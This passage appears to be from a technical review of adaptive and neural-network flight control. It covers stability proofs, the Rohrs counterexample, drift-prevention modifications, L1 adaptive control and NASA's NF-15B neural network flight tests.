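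*u* = −2*x* + 2*r* − Σ*w*ᵢφᵢ(*x*),

and each weight follows the familiar law, d*w*ᵢ/d*t* = γ*e*φᵢ(*x*).

If some set of weights reproduced *f* exactly, the earlier proof would go through unchanged. A finite number of bumps generally cannot do that. Even the best weights leave an approximation error ε(*x*), which the designer assumes is never larger than some number ε₀. Repeating the calculation, with the squared errors of all the weights in place of *g*², gives

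d*V*/d*t* = −2*e*² + *e*ε.

As long as |*e*| is greater than ε₀/2, *V* still falls. Closer to zero, the approximation error can outweigh the first term, and *V* may rise. If ε₀ is 0.2, the proof no longer guarantees that *V* will fall once the tracking error is below 0.1.

Inside that band the weights can keep drifting, so the designer also has to confine them. Gibson and colleagues use projection, which stops the gains at the edge of a set known to contain the right values, and the X-15 redesign by Dydek and colleagues likewise relied on a known maximum for its parameters. Let *W* be the greatest possible distance between the actual weights and the best ones. A few lines of algebra then show that the tracking error eventually comes as close as one likes to, or below,

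√(*W*²/γ + ε₀²/4).

This is called ultimate boundedness, meaning that the error enters a region of known size and stays there, but need not go to zero. With *W* = 3 and ε₀ = 0.2, the limit is 0.95 for γ = 10 and 0.14 for γ = 1,000. No learning rate brings the limit below 0.1, because that part comes from the network's structure. Adding more bumps would lower that part, but would also mean more weights to excite.

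Unlike the earlier result, this one bounds how long the system takes to enter the region, because any excess of *V* over its final limit shrinks at a known rate. But the bound covers only entry into the region, which is large enough to contain a network whose weights are as wrong as their limits permit.

Boundedness of this kind is the standard guarantee in the field. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, describe the basic method as keeping the tracking and estimation errors bounded, and note that training suffers without enough excitation. Reinforcement learning controllers still need excitation. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) proves that the weight errors in its networks are ultimately bounded, but it assumes persistent excitation and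 caps the learning rates.

Deep networks complicate the argument because their output is no longer a simple weighted sum. The cancellation works only to a first approximation. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) explains that the remainder enters the loop as a bounded disturbance. There may also be no single correct set of weights to converge to, because in some networks doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds randomness to a deep network's updates for exploration, so its guarantee of ultimate boundedness is probabilistic.

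### The assumptions, and how damage breaks them

The proof assumes that the plant has a known form and constant parameters, that the sign of the control's effect is known, and that every state is measured. The neural version also requires the state to stay in the region where the network's approximation is accurate. The version worked through here omits noise and unmodeled dynamics.

Known form means that some fixed setting of the adjustable gains would make the plant behave like the reference model. Annaswamy and Fradkov call this the matching condition. Jacklin objects that Lyapunov proofs depend on the matrices that describe the aircraft, and damage may change those matrices. For adaptive control this objection is partly too strong, since the proof above never uses the value of *a*. If *a* jumps from 1 to 2, the ideal gain becomes 4, *V* jumps to a new value, and the proof applies again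 from that point. The proof would not hold if *a* changed continually, because the ideal gain would then move while the controller was adapting to it.

A loss of control effectiveness is more serious for the one-gain controller. Suppose the elevator loses 80 percent of its effect, so that the plant obeys d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + 0.2*u*. A gain of 15 on *x* restores the right speed of response, but the command term has shrunk from 2*r* to 0.4*r*, and changing *k* cannot restore it. Gibson and colleagues avoid this problem by also adapting the gain on the command. After the failure, the ideal feedback and command gains jump from 3 and 2 to 15 and 10. If the controller had exactly the right gains before the failure, its error bound afterward is about 6.45/√γ, more than twice the bound for the earlier controller that started with no feedback gain. The larger gains also require larger movements of the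 control surface, which a damaged aircraft may not be able to make.

Damage can also add effects that the equations have no term for. An airplane that has lost part of one wing may roll whenever its nose rises, and a controller that adapts pitch and roll separately has no gain that can cancel this coupling. Emami and colleagues single out the common design in which a neural network supplements a controller built for the undamaged aircraft, because the two together can produce excessive commands after a severe failure.

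Measuring every state requires sensors that the same accident may destroy. A controller can estimate the missing states from the remaining sensors, but the proof then needs more assumptions. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the designer must know the plant's order, roughly its number of states, and the plant must have stable zeros. Stable zeros mean, approximately, that no hidden motion grows without bound while the measured output is held steady. Structural damage could change either property.

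The limit on the approximation error holds only over a bounded range of states. *Online Identification using Adaptive Laws and Neural Networks* (2025), which concerns several quadrotors carrying one payload, therefore has to prove that the networks' inputs stay within such a range. In the one-state example, suppose the bumps cover pitch rates from −5 to 5 and the reference model stays between −1 and 1. If the tracking error cannot exceed 3, then *x* stays between −4 and 4, within the range the argument assumes. If a collision throws *x* to 8, beyond all the bumps, the network's output is close to zero, its weights hardly change, and nothing limits the approximation error.

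The sign of the control effect matters most. A partial loss of effectiveness doesn't change the sign, so the X-15 redesign could take it as known and still tolerate a badly weakened surface. But a wing that has lost stiffness can twist so much under load that its aileron rolls the aircraft the wrong way. With the sign reversed, the term that should cancel −*egx* reinforces the error instead. In the gust example, the displacement of 0.1 that the correct controller halted after three seconds now sends both *x* and *k* to infinity in about three seconds. In practice, the controller would drive the surface to its stop. Emami and colleagues point to Nussbaum functions as a remedy when the sign is unknown. These make the gain swing between positive and negative values, more widely each time, until one sign works, so the controller may push the aircraft the wrong way during part of the search.

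## Counterexamples to the proofs and repairs to the adaptation law

The proof in the previous section leaves out sensor noise and unmodeled dynamics, and every real aircraft has both. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) added them to simulations of the leading adaptive controllers of the day, and the controllers went unstable even though they all had stability proofs. The revised paper, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), contains what engineers now call the Rohrs counterexample.

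### An easy plant that went unstable

The design was based on the plant 2/(*s* + 1). Here *s* stands for differentiation, so the input *u* and output *y* obey d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 2*u*. The simulated plant also had a factor that the design left out, 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229). This factor passes a steady signal unchanged and delays a slowly varying one by about 0.13 seconds, as an actuator might.

The controller applied *u* = *k*₁*y* + *k*₂*r* and adapted both gains so that the output would follow the reference model 3/(*s* + 3). Without the extra factor, the ideal gains are −1 and 1.5. Even with that factor, a fixed-gain loop stays stable until *k*₁ falls to about −17, so fixed gains could have controlled this plant with plenty of margin.

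The adaptive controller started with gains of −0.65 and 1.14 and learning rates of 1. Rohrs and his colleagues tried several commands and several disturbances added to the output:

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Output seems to settle, then unstable within 560 seconds |
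| 0 | 3 (constant) | Output seems to settle, then unstable within 1,120 seconds |

At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the full plant responds half a cycle late, so a correction at that frequency adds to the error. The adaptation law makes this worse because it multiplies the error by a signal of the same frequency and integrates the product, which steadily strengthens the controller's response at that frequency. In the first run, the loop became unstable even though both gains still had values at which a fixed controller would have been stable.

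The runs with a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8*t* or a constant 3 failed because of parameter drift. A sine wave multiplied by itself averages one half, so an oscillation that appears in both the error and the measured output pushes the gain in one direction for as long as it lasts. Rohrs and colleagues found that any persistent disturbance had this effect under a constant command, and that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output. When they reduced the damping of the neglected factor, a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8*t* was enough to cause instability. Filtering the output or the error did not solve the problem.

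None of this contradicts the proofs, which assume that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between the control signal and the output. The design assumed a relative degree of one, but the simulated plant's was three. The proofs use this assumption to guarantee that a certain part of the loop never lags by more than 90 degrees, and Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that even small neglected lags can destroy that property. Every physical plant has such lags, so the assumption is never exactly true.

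The 1982 paper reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths, but those simulations contained errors, and the disturbances in the 1985 paper range from 0.1 to 3. In 1982 the group denied that the algorithms were "serious practical alternatives" to other methods, but in 1985 it accepted them where engineers could guarantee stability in some other way, for example by switching to a known stable backup controller.

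### How noise raises a gain

The one-gain controller from the previous section shows how drift works. Take the unstable plant d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u* with a command of zero. The sensor reports *y* = *x* + noise, and the controller applies *u* = −*ky*. The reference model stays at zero, so the tracking error is simply *y*, and the adaptation law becomes

d*k*/d*t* = γ*y*².

Because *y*² is never negative, the gain can only rise. Suppose the noise has a root-mean-square size of 0.1 and changes too fast for the aircraft to follow. Then *y*² averages about 0.01, and with γ = 10 the gain rises by about 0.1 a second.

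In the design equations this is harmless, because any gain above 1 stabilizes the plant. But suppose that the designer neglected two lags of 0.1 seconds each, one in the actuator and one in a sensor filter. The behavior of the loop then depends on the roots of

(*s* − 1)(0.1*s* + 1)² + *k* = 0.

Multiplying this out gives 0.01*s*³ + 0.19*s*² + 0.8*s* + (*k* − 1) = 0. The Routh test, a standard check on such equations, shows that the loop is stable only if *k* is above 1 and 0.19 × 0.8 is greater than 0.01(*k* − 1), so *k* must stay below 16.2. A gain that starts at its ideal value of 3 reaches that limit in 132 seconds.

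During those two minutes the pitch rate stays near zero and the tracking error looks like ordinary sensor noise. The only early sign is that the elevator command becomes noisier. Then the aircraft starts to oscillate about 1.4 times a second, which makes *y*² larger and the gain rise faster. The X-15's gain changer, by contrast, was designed to lower the gain when it detected an oscillation. Halving the noise only postpones the failure to about nine minutes, since the drift depends on the square of the noise.

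Annaswamy and Fradkov compare drift to integrator windup, a familiar fault in ordinary controllers in which an integrator keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove until its output becomes enormous. In drift, the controller cannot remove the sensor noise, and the integrator's output is the gain.

### Was the counterexample fair?

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, said he thought the paper had missed part of the explanation, which was a lack of excitation. As in the earlier cruise example, a constant command cannot determine two gains. In the Rohrs plant, the output settles at the commanded value whenever *k*₁ + *k*₂ = 0.5. The ideal gains of −1 and 1.5 satisfy this, but so do −17 and 17.5. Disturbances can therefore push the gains along a line of apparently correct values until the loop becomes unstable.

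Åström recommended a sinusoidal command slow enough to avoid exciting the neglected dynamics and strong enough to overcome the noise. Under his principle, "don't fit a model to bad data", the controller could add its own perturbations or stop adapting if the pilot's commands did not meet these conditions.

The one-gain example supports him. If the pilot holds a command of 1, noise still pushes the gain up, but a gain that is too high now produces a tracking error that pushes it back down. The drift stops at a gain of 3.02, where the two effects balance.

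Rohrs and his colleagues reasonably replied that the excitation also has to be at low frequencies, because the signals at 16.1 radians per second would count as exciting under the usual definition and still destabilized the loop. Even with low-frequency excitation, the controller may tolerate only an extremely small modeling error. This objection matters a great deal for aircraft, which may cruise smoothly for hours. The disagreement was evidently friendly, since Rohrs and Stein wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* with Åström the same year (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

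### Six repairs and their prices

Most repairs change the adaptation law so that noise cannot make a gain drift away. The table shows six of them applied to the one-gain example, with neglected lags, γ = 10, a command of zero and a starting gain of 3. The noise is assumed to be Gaussian and too fast to move the aircraft, with a root-mean-square size of 0.1 or 0.2.

| Repair | d*k*/d*t* | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
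|---|---|---|---|
| None | γ*ey* | Passes 16.2 in 132 seconds | Passes 16.2 in 33 seconds |
| Dead zone | γ*ey* if ∣*e*∣ > 0.3, otherwise 0 | Passes 16.2 in about 75 minutes | Passes 16.2 in about a minute |
| Sigma modification | γ(*ey* − σ*k*), with σ = 0.002 | Settles at 5 | Passes 16.2 in 75 seconds |
| Error modification | γ(*ey* − μ∣*e*∣*k*), with μ = 0.02 | Settles at 6.3 | Settles at 12.5 |
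| Projection | γ*ey*, but no increase above *k* = 10 | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 |
| Normalization | γ*ey*/(1 + *y*²) | Passes 16.2 in 136 seconds | Passes 16.2 in 37 seconds |
| Optimal control modification | γ(*ey* − ½ν*y*²*k*), with ν = 0.2 | Settles at 10 | Settles at 10 |

A dead zone switches learning off when the error is small. It stops drift completely only if the designer knows a limit that the noise never exceeds, and it also keeps the controller from learning from real errors of that size. For example, with a command of 1 and a gain of 2.54, the pitch rate would settle at 1.3 and the controller would not improve further.

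The sigma modification adds a leak that pulls the gain toward zero. The gain settles where the leak balances the noise, at the average of *y*² divided by σ, so doubling the noise quadruples the gain. A larger σ would tolerate more noise, but the controller would also lose what it had learned. With σ = 0.1 and noise of 0.1, the leak pulls the gain down to 1, and the aircraft settles at a pitch rate of 0.3 with the stick centered. Designers can make the gain leak toward a fixed design value instead of zero. This works well on an undamaged aircraft, but after damage it pulls the gain toward a value suited to the undamaged aircraft.

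In the error modification, the leak is proportional to the size of the error, so the controller stops forgetting when it is tracking perfectly. The gain settles at a value proportional to the noise rather than to its square. But sensor noise keeps the measured error from staying at zero, so some forgetting continues, and the designer still has to choose μ for an assumed noise level.

Projection, which also confined the weights in the neural network proof, stops the drift regardless of the noise. But the designer has to know what range the right gain could fall in. In the previous section, an elevator that lost 80 percent of its effect needed a feedback gain of 15. With a cap of 10, that aircraft would respond at half the intended speed, even though the weakened elevator would make a much higher gain safe.

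Early repairs had only local guarantees. *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984), for example, proposed a modified law that works if the signals start within a certain region. For projection, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved a stronger result that covers any bounded command and any starting error. Their argument follows the gain around a cycle:

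1. A large error drives the gain quickly to its limit.
2. At the limit, the controller is almost a fixed linear one. If the designer chose a limit at which that fixed controller is stable, the error stays bounded.
3. The gain can move away from the limit only when the error is no larger than the peak of the reference model's output.
4. If the error grows large again, the cycle repeats.

The Rohrs plant satisfies their conditions for some choice of limit. For the one-gain example, their formulas allow a limit between 3 and 16.2. The proof addresses only part of the counterexample, because it covers plants with a single modeled state and its equations omit sensor noise and outside disturbances. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues claim a similar result for linear plants whose states can all be measured.

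Normalization addresses a different problem, the error caused by neglected dynamics, which tends to grow with the signals in the loop. It divides the update by a measure of their size, which keeps the error's effect on the gain bounded. At *y* = 10 this makes the update 101 times smaller. It also slows learning during a violent upset, when the pilot most needs help. At small signals normalization hardly changes anything, as the table shows, so designers who want to stop drift have to combine it with another repair.

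The theorem in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows an unmodeled effect that grows with the signals, provided that it stays below a certain fraction of them. This limit is harder to manage with a neural network. A deeper or wider network may describe the plant more accurately, which leaves a smaller unmodeled effect, but it may also lower the allowed fraction.

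Nguyen's *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain* derives NASA's optimal control modification by choosing the adaptation law to minimize the accumulated squared tracking error. The resulting damping term is proportional to *y*², as is the term that causes the drift, so the gain in the one-gain example settles at 2/ν whatever the noise level. However, the modification introduces a lasting error. With ν = 0.2, a command of 1 produces a pitch rate of 1.33, and no learning rate removes the difference.

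Burken, Nguyen and Griffin, in *Adaptive Flight Control Design with Optimal Control Modification on an F-18 Aircraft*, tested this law in simulation at Mach 0.5 and 15,000 feet. They jammed the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, 2.5 degrees from its normal position. Without adaptation the aircraft stayed banked at 10 degrees with 8 degrees of sideslip, while with adaptation both angles returned to about zero. Because the comparison was with a controller that did not adapt, it doesn't show that this repair is better than the others. The only delay they added was a hundredth of a second, which they concede may be too little for some designs.

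### Time-delay margin

The usual gain and phase margins apply only to linear loops with constant parameters, and Nguyen identifies the lack of a standard tool for adaptive loops as a major obstacle to certification.

The time-delay margin is a common substitute. It is the longest extra delay a loop can have without becoming unstable, and engineers can measure it in simulation by inserting longer and longer delays. It applies to both linear and nonlinear loops, and a delay has the same practical meaning in each.

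With a constant gain, the one-gain loop with its two neglected lags has a delay margin of 0.26 seconds at *k* = 3, 0.10 seconds at 6, 0.03 seconds at 10 and zero at 16.2. With the settings in the table, projection and the optimal control modification would stop the drift at a gain where the loop could barely tolerate any further delay. Capping the gain at 6 would be safer but would leave even less room to compensate for damage.

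Fast learning reduces the margin even without drift. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* shows that under the unmodified law the margin tends to zero as learning gets faster. The paper's example uses the same unstable plant, without the neglected lags and with a slower reference model. A delay of 0.002 seconds made the unmodified controller unstable. With the optimal control modification and ν = 0.2, the controller tolerated a delay of almost 0.28 seconds.

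Nguyen could calculate that figure because, at very high learning rates, the modified controller behaves like a fixed linear one. Its feedback gain in the example is 1/ν = 5, and the delay margin is

arccos(1/5) / √(5² − 1) = 0.2795 seconds.

In the simulation the response began to diverge at exactly that delay.

The linear behavior also makes test results easier to extend to other commands. A command of 1 produced a final output of 1.5, and a command of 2 produced 3. The output doubled with the command, but it was 50 percent too high both times. With the sigma modification (σ = 0.2), the same commands gave 1.28 and 2.18, so an engineer could not have predicted the second result by doubling the first. The error modification (μ = 0.2) was far more accurate, giving 1.00 and 1.97, although its oscillations changed in frequency and size when the command doubled.

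Nguyen writes that nobody can calculate the delay margin analytically for the sigma and error modifications. Engineers have to estimate it from simulations, and each estimate applies only to the command, disturbances and learned gains in that simulation.

### L1 adaptive control

Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan took a different approach to fast learning. Their method, L1 adaptive control, lets the estimator learn very quickly but passes its result through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes, before it reaches the control surfaces. For the one-gain plant it works roughly as follows:

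1. A predictor computes the expected pitch rate *x̂* from d*x̂*/d*t* = −2*x̂* + *u* + η, where η stands for every effect that the reference model leaves out.
2. A fast adaptation law adjusts η until the prediction matches the measurement.
3. The controller computes 2*r* − η, which would cancel the unwanted effects, and filters it to obtain the command *u*.

Nguyen explains that the filter keeps the oscillations of fast adaptation out of the command, but that the aircraft therefore no longer follows the original reference model exactly. Proponents claim that the method guarantees limits on the error both early in adaptation and later, that these limits tighten as learning gets faster, and that the delay margin does not shrink to zero. The guarantees require a filter fast enough for the largest uncertainty the designer expects. The method is named after the L1 norm, the mathematical measure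 of size used in that requirement.

Critics, including the control theorists Petros Ioannou and Romeo Ortega, argued in the 2010s that the method approaches a fixed linear controller and hardly needs the adaptation. The one-gain example shows why. If the estimator is almost perfect, η equals d*x*/d*t* + 2*x* − *u*. A simple filter with bandwidth ω makes the command change at the rate

d*u*/d*t* = ω(2*r* − η − *u*) = ω(2*r* − 2*x* − d*x*/d*t*).

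The command *u* cancels on the right-hand side, and integrating what remains gives, apart from a constant,

*u* = −ω*x* + 2ω∫(*r* − *x*)d*t*.

This is a proportional-integral controller, one of the oldest designs in engineering. It has no learned parameter, and the equation no longer contains the unknown property of the aircraft. With the two neglected lags included, the loop is stable if ω is between about 2.0 and 7.9 radians per second. An engineer can establish this with the same Routh test as before.

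The method's defenders say it is meant to stay close to a predictable system. They also point out that the method applies to nonlinear and time-varying plants, for which the equivalent fixed controller may be less obvious. Predictability is an advantage for certification. But if the guarantees come from the filter and the limiting linear controller, an applicant could often certify that controller directly and leave out the fast estimator.

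NASA flew an L1 controller in 2010 and 2011 on AirSTAR, a remotely piloted jet transport model at 5.5 percent scale. Without gain scheduling, the controller kept the model flyable when engineers artificially degraded its stability and when the pilot took it to angles of attack beyond the stall. The test was demanding because motions at that scale are about four times faster than on the full-size aircraft, so delays do more harm. The flights are weaker evidence for adaptation itself, because integral action in an ordinary controller also removes the steady effects of a failure. Flying the equivalent linear controller through the same failures would show how much the fast estimator contributed.

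## NASA's neural network flights on the F-15

In early 2006 NASA began flying a piloted F-15 with a neural network that learned during flight and altered the commands to the control surfaces. The network's adaptation law included several of the fixes described above, including dead zones, error modification and limits on the weights. The network restored much of the aircraft's lost stability in one kind of simulated failure, but made one pilot's roll control markedly worse in another.

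### From a fixed network to one that learned

NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California ran the Intelligent Flight Control System program to help pilots land after a major failure or combat damage. The test aircraft, the NF-15B, had canards (small wing-like surfaces ahead of the main wings) and no mechanical linkage between the stick and the control surfaces. Engineers could therefore simulate a failure in software and switch it off again.

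The program's original network learned only before flight. Engineers trained it on wind tunnel data to supply the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, numbers that describe, for example, how strongly the nose pitches when the angle of attack changes. According to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), the network then stayed fixed throughout the flight. The aircraft made 15 flights with it in 1999 and flew with it again in 2002. During flight, the computer kept recalculating the controller's gains from the network's output, which is probably what FlightGlobal meant when it wrote that the software could "relearn" to fly the aircraft six times a second.

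After the 1999 flights, engineers discovered that they had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the mistake had degraded the pitch handling. When the program resumed in 2001, the team left the mistake in to give the learning software a real error to find.

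That software, called Generation 1, flew in the summer of 2003. In its indirect scheme, one algorithm estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's motion, and a second network learned how they differed from the wind tunnel values. During a 15-second automatic maneuver that moved the surfaces at different frequencies, the algorithm changed one pitching derivative by more than 50 percent, and repeating the maneuver gave almost the same correction. Its estimates of vertical force were less repeatable. NASA recorded the corrections but did not pass them to the controller, so they did not affect the flight.

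Even this limited test had a problem with excitation. The algorithm originally estimated 26 derivatives, but a pilot's commands move several control surfaces together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart, so the team cut the number to 13.

Generation 2, which flew in 2006, was a direct scheme. Its network adjusted the commands in response to the tracking error, without identifying what had changed in the aircraft.

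### How Generation 2 worked

The pitch controller combined four parts:

1. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired pitch rate and pitch acceleration.
2. An error compensator added a correction based on the tracking error, its integral and its rate of change.
3. The neural network computed a further correction to the acceleration command.
4. Dynamic inversion converted the resulting command into a movement of the tail.

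Dynamic inversion solves the aircraft's equation of motion for the control input *u* that produces a desired acceleration *v*. If d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bu*, the controller applies *u* = (*v* − *ax*)/*b*. With the right values of *a* and *b*, the aircraft accelerates exactly as commanded. NASA used a simplified model, and Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues, in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, describe an initial version with constant values for a single flight condition. The compensator was meant to correct the resulting errors, and the network was meant to correct errors too large for the compensator, such as those after damage.

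The network was a simplified sigma-pi network. The full version multiplies its inputs together in every combination (the "pi") and adds up the weighted products (the "sigma"). Three inputs give eight terms, including a constant, and six would give 64. NASA removed the products to limit the number of weights, speed up learning and make each input's effect easier to analyze. That left seven weights for pitch:

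| Weight | Input |
|---|---|
| WQ1 | Pitch command, including the compensator's correction |
| WQ2 | Pitch error |
| WQ3 | Integral of the pitch error |
| WQ4 | Roll command |
| WQ5 | Yaw command |
| WQ6 | A constant, for restoring balance |
| WQ7 | Angle of attack |

The roll network had six weights and the yaw network had ten. Since each output was a weighted sum, changing the weights WQ2 or WQ3 had the same effect as changing a gain in the error compensator. These networks were closer to the one-gain controller in the earlier examples than to a deep network.

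For a weight *w* with input φ, the adaptation law was

d*w*/d*t* = −*G*(*E*φ + *L*∣*E*∣*w*).

Here *E* is an error signal built from the tracking error, its integral and its rate of change, *G* is the learning rate, and *L* sets the strength of the error modification. The computer updated the weights 80 times a second. The controller subtracted the network's output, so a more negative WQ1 strengthened the response to a command.

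Without the absolute value in the second term, the leak would turn into growth whenever the error was negative. With a steady input and an error that keeps the same sign, the weight stops changing when its size reaches ∣φ∣/*L*. This limit grows with the size of the input, so vigorous flying raises it.

Engineers set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive maneuvers in a simulator, with no failures simulated. Each of the 23 weights had its own threshold and a fixed limit on its size. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues cite a Lyapunov stability proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded.

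### Recovering from a loss of stability

The NF-15B's canards normally move with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft from being unstable in pitch. NASA simulated damage by multiplying this movement by a number. A multiplier of 1 leaves the movement normal, 0 holds the canards still, and −1.5 moves them 1.5 times as far in the opposite direction.

The 2006 flights went only as far as −0.5, and the aircraft was more stable than the simulation predicted. Two pilots rated its handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). For precise tracking in formation flight, their ratings improved from 3 and 4 without the network to 2 from both with it. The fixed controller already performed fairly well, so NASA changed the software to allow larger failures.

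Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports the later flights. After a set of training maneuvers (sharp stick movements, rolls and turns at up to 4 g), the pilot performed a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed. Engineers combined the measured response of the aircraft with a mathematical model of the controller to calculate the stability margins:

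| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without / with adaptation | Phase margin without / with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −5.3 / −6.3 dB | 47.3° / 47.1° |
| −1.0 | −3.1 / −6.5 dB | 41.3° / 47.3° |
| −1.25 | −2.5 / −4.6 dB | 27.6° / 41.3° |
| −1.5 | −1.7 / −5.0 dB | 17.4° / 46.3° |
| −1.75 | −0.6 dB / not flown | 12.4° / not flown |

A negative gain margin here measures how much gain the loop could lose before becoming unstable, although it usually suggests an unstable loop. The one-gain controller with neglected lags was stable for gains between 1 and 16.2. At a gain of 3, its gain could fall by a factor of 3 (−9.5 decibels) or rise by a factor of 5.4 (+14.6 decibels) before reaching those limits. The canard failure weakened the pitch loop and pushed the aircraft toward the lower limit. At a multiplier of −1.5, the fixed controller could lose only 18 percent of its gain before becoming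 unstable, while the adapted one could lose 44 percent.

This is good evidence that adaptation helped with the failure NASA simulated, but the table covers only the lower limit. The table also overstates the gain in tolerance to time delay. Dividing the phase margin by the frequency at which NASA measured it gives the extra delay the loop could withstand. At −1.5, adaptation raised this delay from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds, while the phase margin nearly tripled. At −1.0, adaptation reduced it from 0.24 to 0.20 seconds, because the stronger loop also acted at a higher frequency.

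The margins with adaptation are for a controller with fixed weights, which never flew in exactly that form. Standard frequency analysis requires constant gains, so Bosworth set each weight to its average over the sweep, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Calculations using the weights from different moments gave results on either side of the directly measured response, which supports the approximation.

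### Weights that would not settle

Ideally, the weights would have changed when the failure appeared, and then the weights would have settled. WQ2 came closest, changing in proportion to the size of the failure. WQ3 and WQ7 did not clearly converge for the larger failures. WQ3 kept adjusting because the integral of the error stayed outside its dead zone for a long time. Pushing the nose down after a turn reduced the magnitude of WQ7, while other maneuvers increased it.

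The frequency sweep caused a particularly large change. An aircraft cannot follow very fast stick movements and isn't meant to. The reference model also responds less to them, but the remaining difference between its response and the aircraft's was large enough to trigger learning. Pilots do not perform frequency sweeps on ordinary flights, but Bosworth suggests that a gust or an abrupt maneuver to avoid a collision could have a similar effect.

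At a multiplier of −1.5, the pilot repeated the sweep without resetting the weights. The weights kept changing, and WQ1 reached its limit of −0.5. The loop gain kept rising, which reduced the margin against too much gain and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely after the second sweep, but its response also showed signs of a resonance at about 15 radians per second (2.4 cycles per second).

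The network adapted to reduce the tracking error and had no measurement of the stability margin. Because a higher gain reduced that error, the adaptation law could keep raising the gain until the error modification or a weight limit stopped it. At first, the higher gain helped both tracking and stability, since a weakened loop needs more gain for both. Past a certain point, more gain still improved tracking but reduced the stability margin.

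Even with the extra gain, the aircraft missed its model-following target, an envelope around the reference model's response within which pilots cannot feel the difference. Adaptation did bring the aircraft's response closer to the model's and made it more consistent from one failure to another. Bosworth proposed feeding a measured stability margin into the adaptation law, or adapting the reference model as well, so that a damaged aircraft would not have to respond like a healthy one.

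Burken and colleagues attribute the rising gain partly to the choice of inputs. WQ1's input φ included the compensator's output, which the computer derived from the same tracking error as the learning signal *E*. The output and *E* usually had the same sign, so their product pushed the weight in one direction. This is nearly the same fault as the noise-driven drift in the one-gain example.

Time delay made the problem worse. The network ran on a separate computer, and exchanging data with the flight control computer took four or five steps, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds. The delay produced tracking errors that no weight could remove, and these errors kept WQ1 growing. Bosworth expected the network to respond once the margin became small enough for oscillations to begin. But according to Burken and colleagues' analysis, the oscillations would have made the weight grow even faster.

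### A jammed tail surface

In the other main test, NASA froze the left stabilator at its trim position (the setting for steady flight) or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The two stabilators provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one frozen, a pitch command produced half the usual pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that pulling or pushing the stick produced more roll rate than pitch rate.

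Two pilots then tried to hold a precise position beside another aircraft. Both had rated the undamaged aircraft 2 for this task. With the failure, they gave these ratings, where lower is better:

| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
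| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A liked the network in the 2-degree case and found the aircraft less sluggish. Measurements also showed an improvement, with about 30 percent less unwanted roll near the aircraft's natural pitch frequency. Pilot B's ratings of 7 were due to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft oscillating.

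Once the controller had rebalanced the aircraft, the aircraft responded to small commands in practically the same way after all three failures, so they should have felt nearly the same to the pilot. The differences in Pilot B's roll ratings therefore probably came from the learned weights, which ended up at different values on each run.

To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the final weights into a linear model and changed them one at a time. The main cause in the 2-degree case was WQ4, which fed roll commands into the pitch axis. Setting it to zero restored a normal roll response but brought back some of the unwanted pitching. Strengthening a roll weight, WP1, from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback.

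A dead zone kept the network from making that useful correction in roll. Even while Pilot B was oscillating in roll, the roll errors stayed below the threshold for WP1, which engineers had set from maneuvers in a healthy aircraft. Other weights had lower thresholds relative to their signals and kept learning. In the repeated pitch sweep, the dead zones had not stopped WQ1 from running to its limit.

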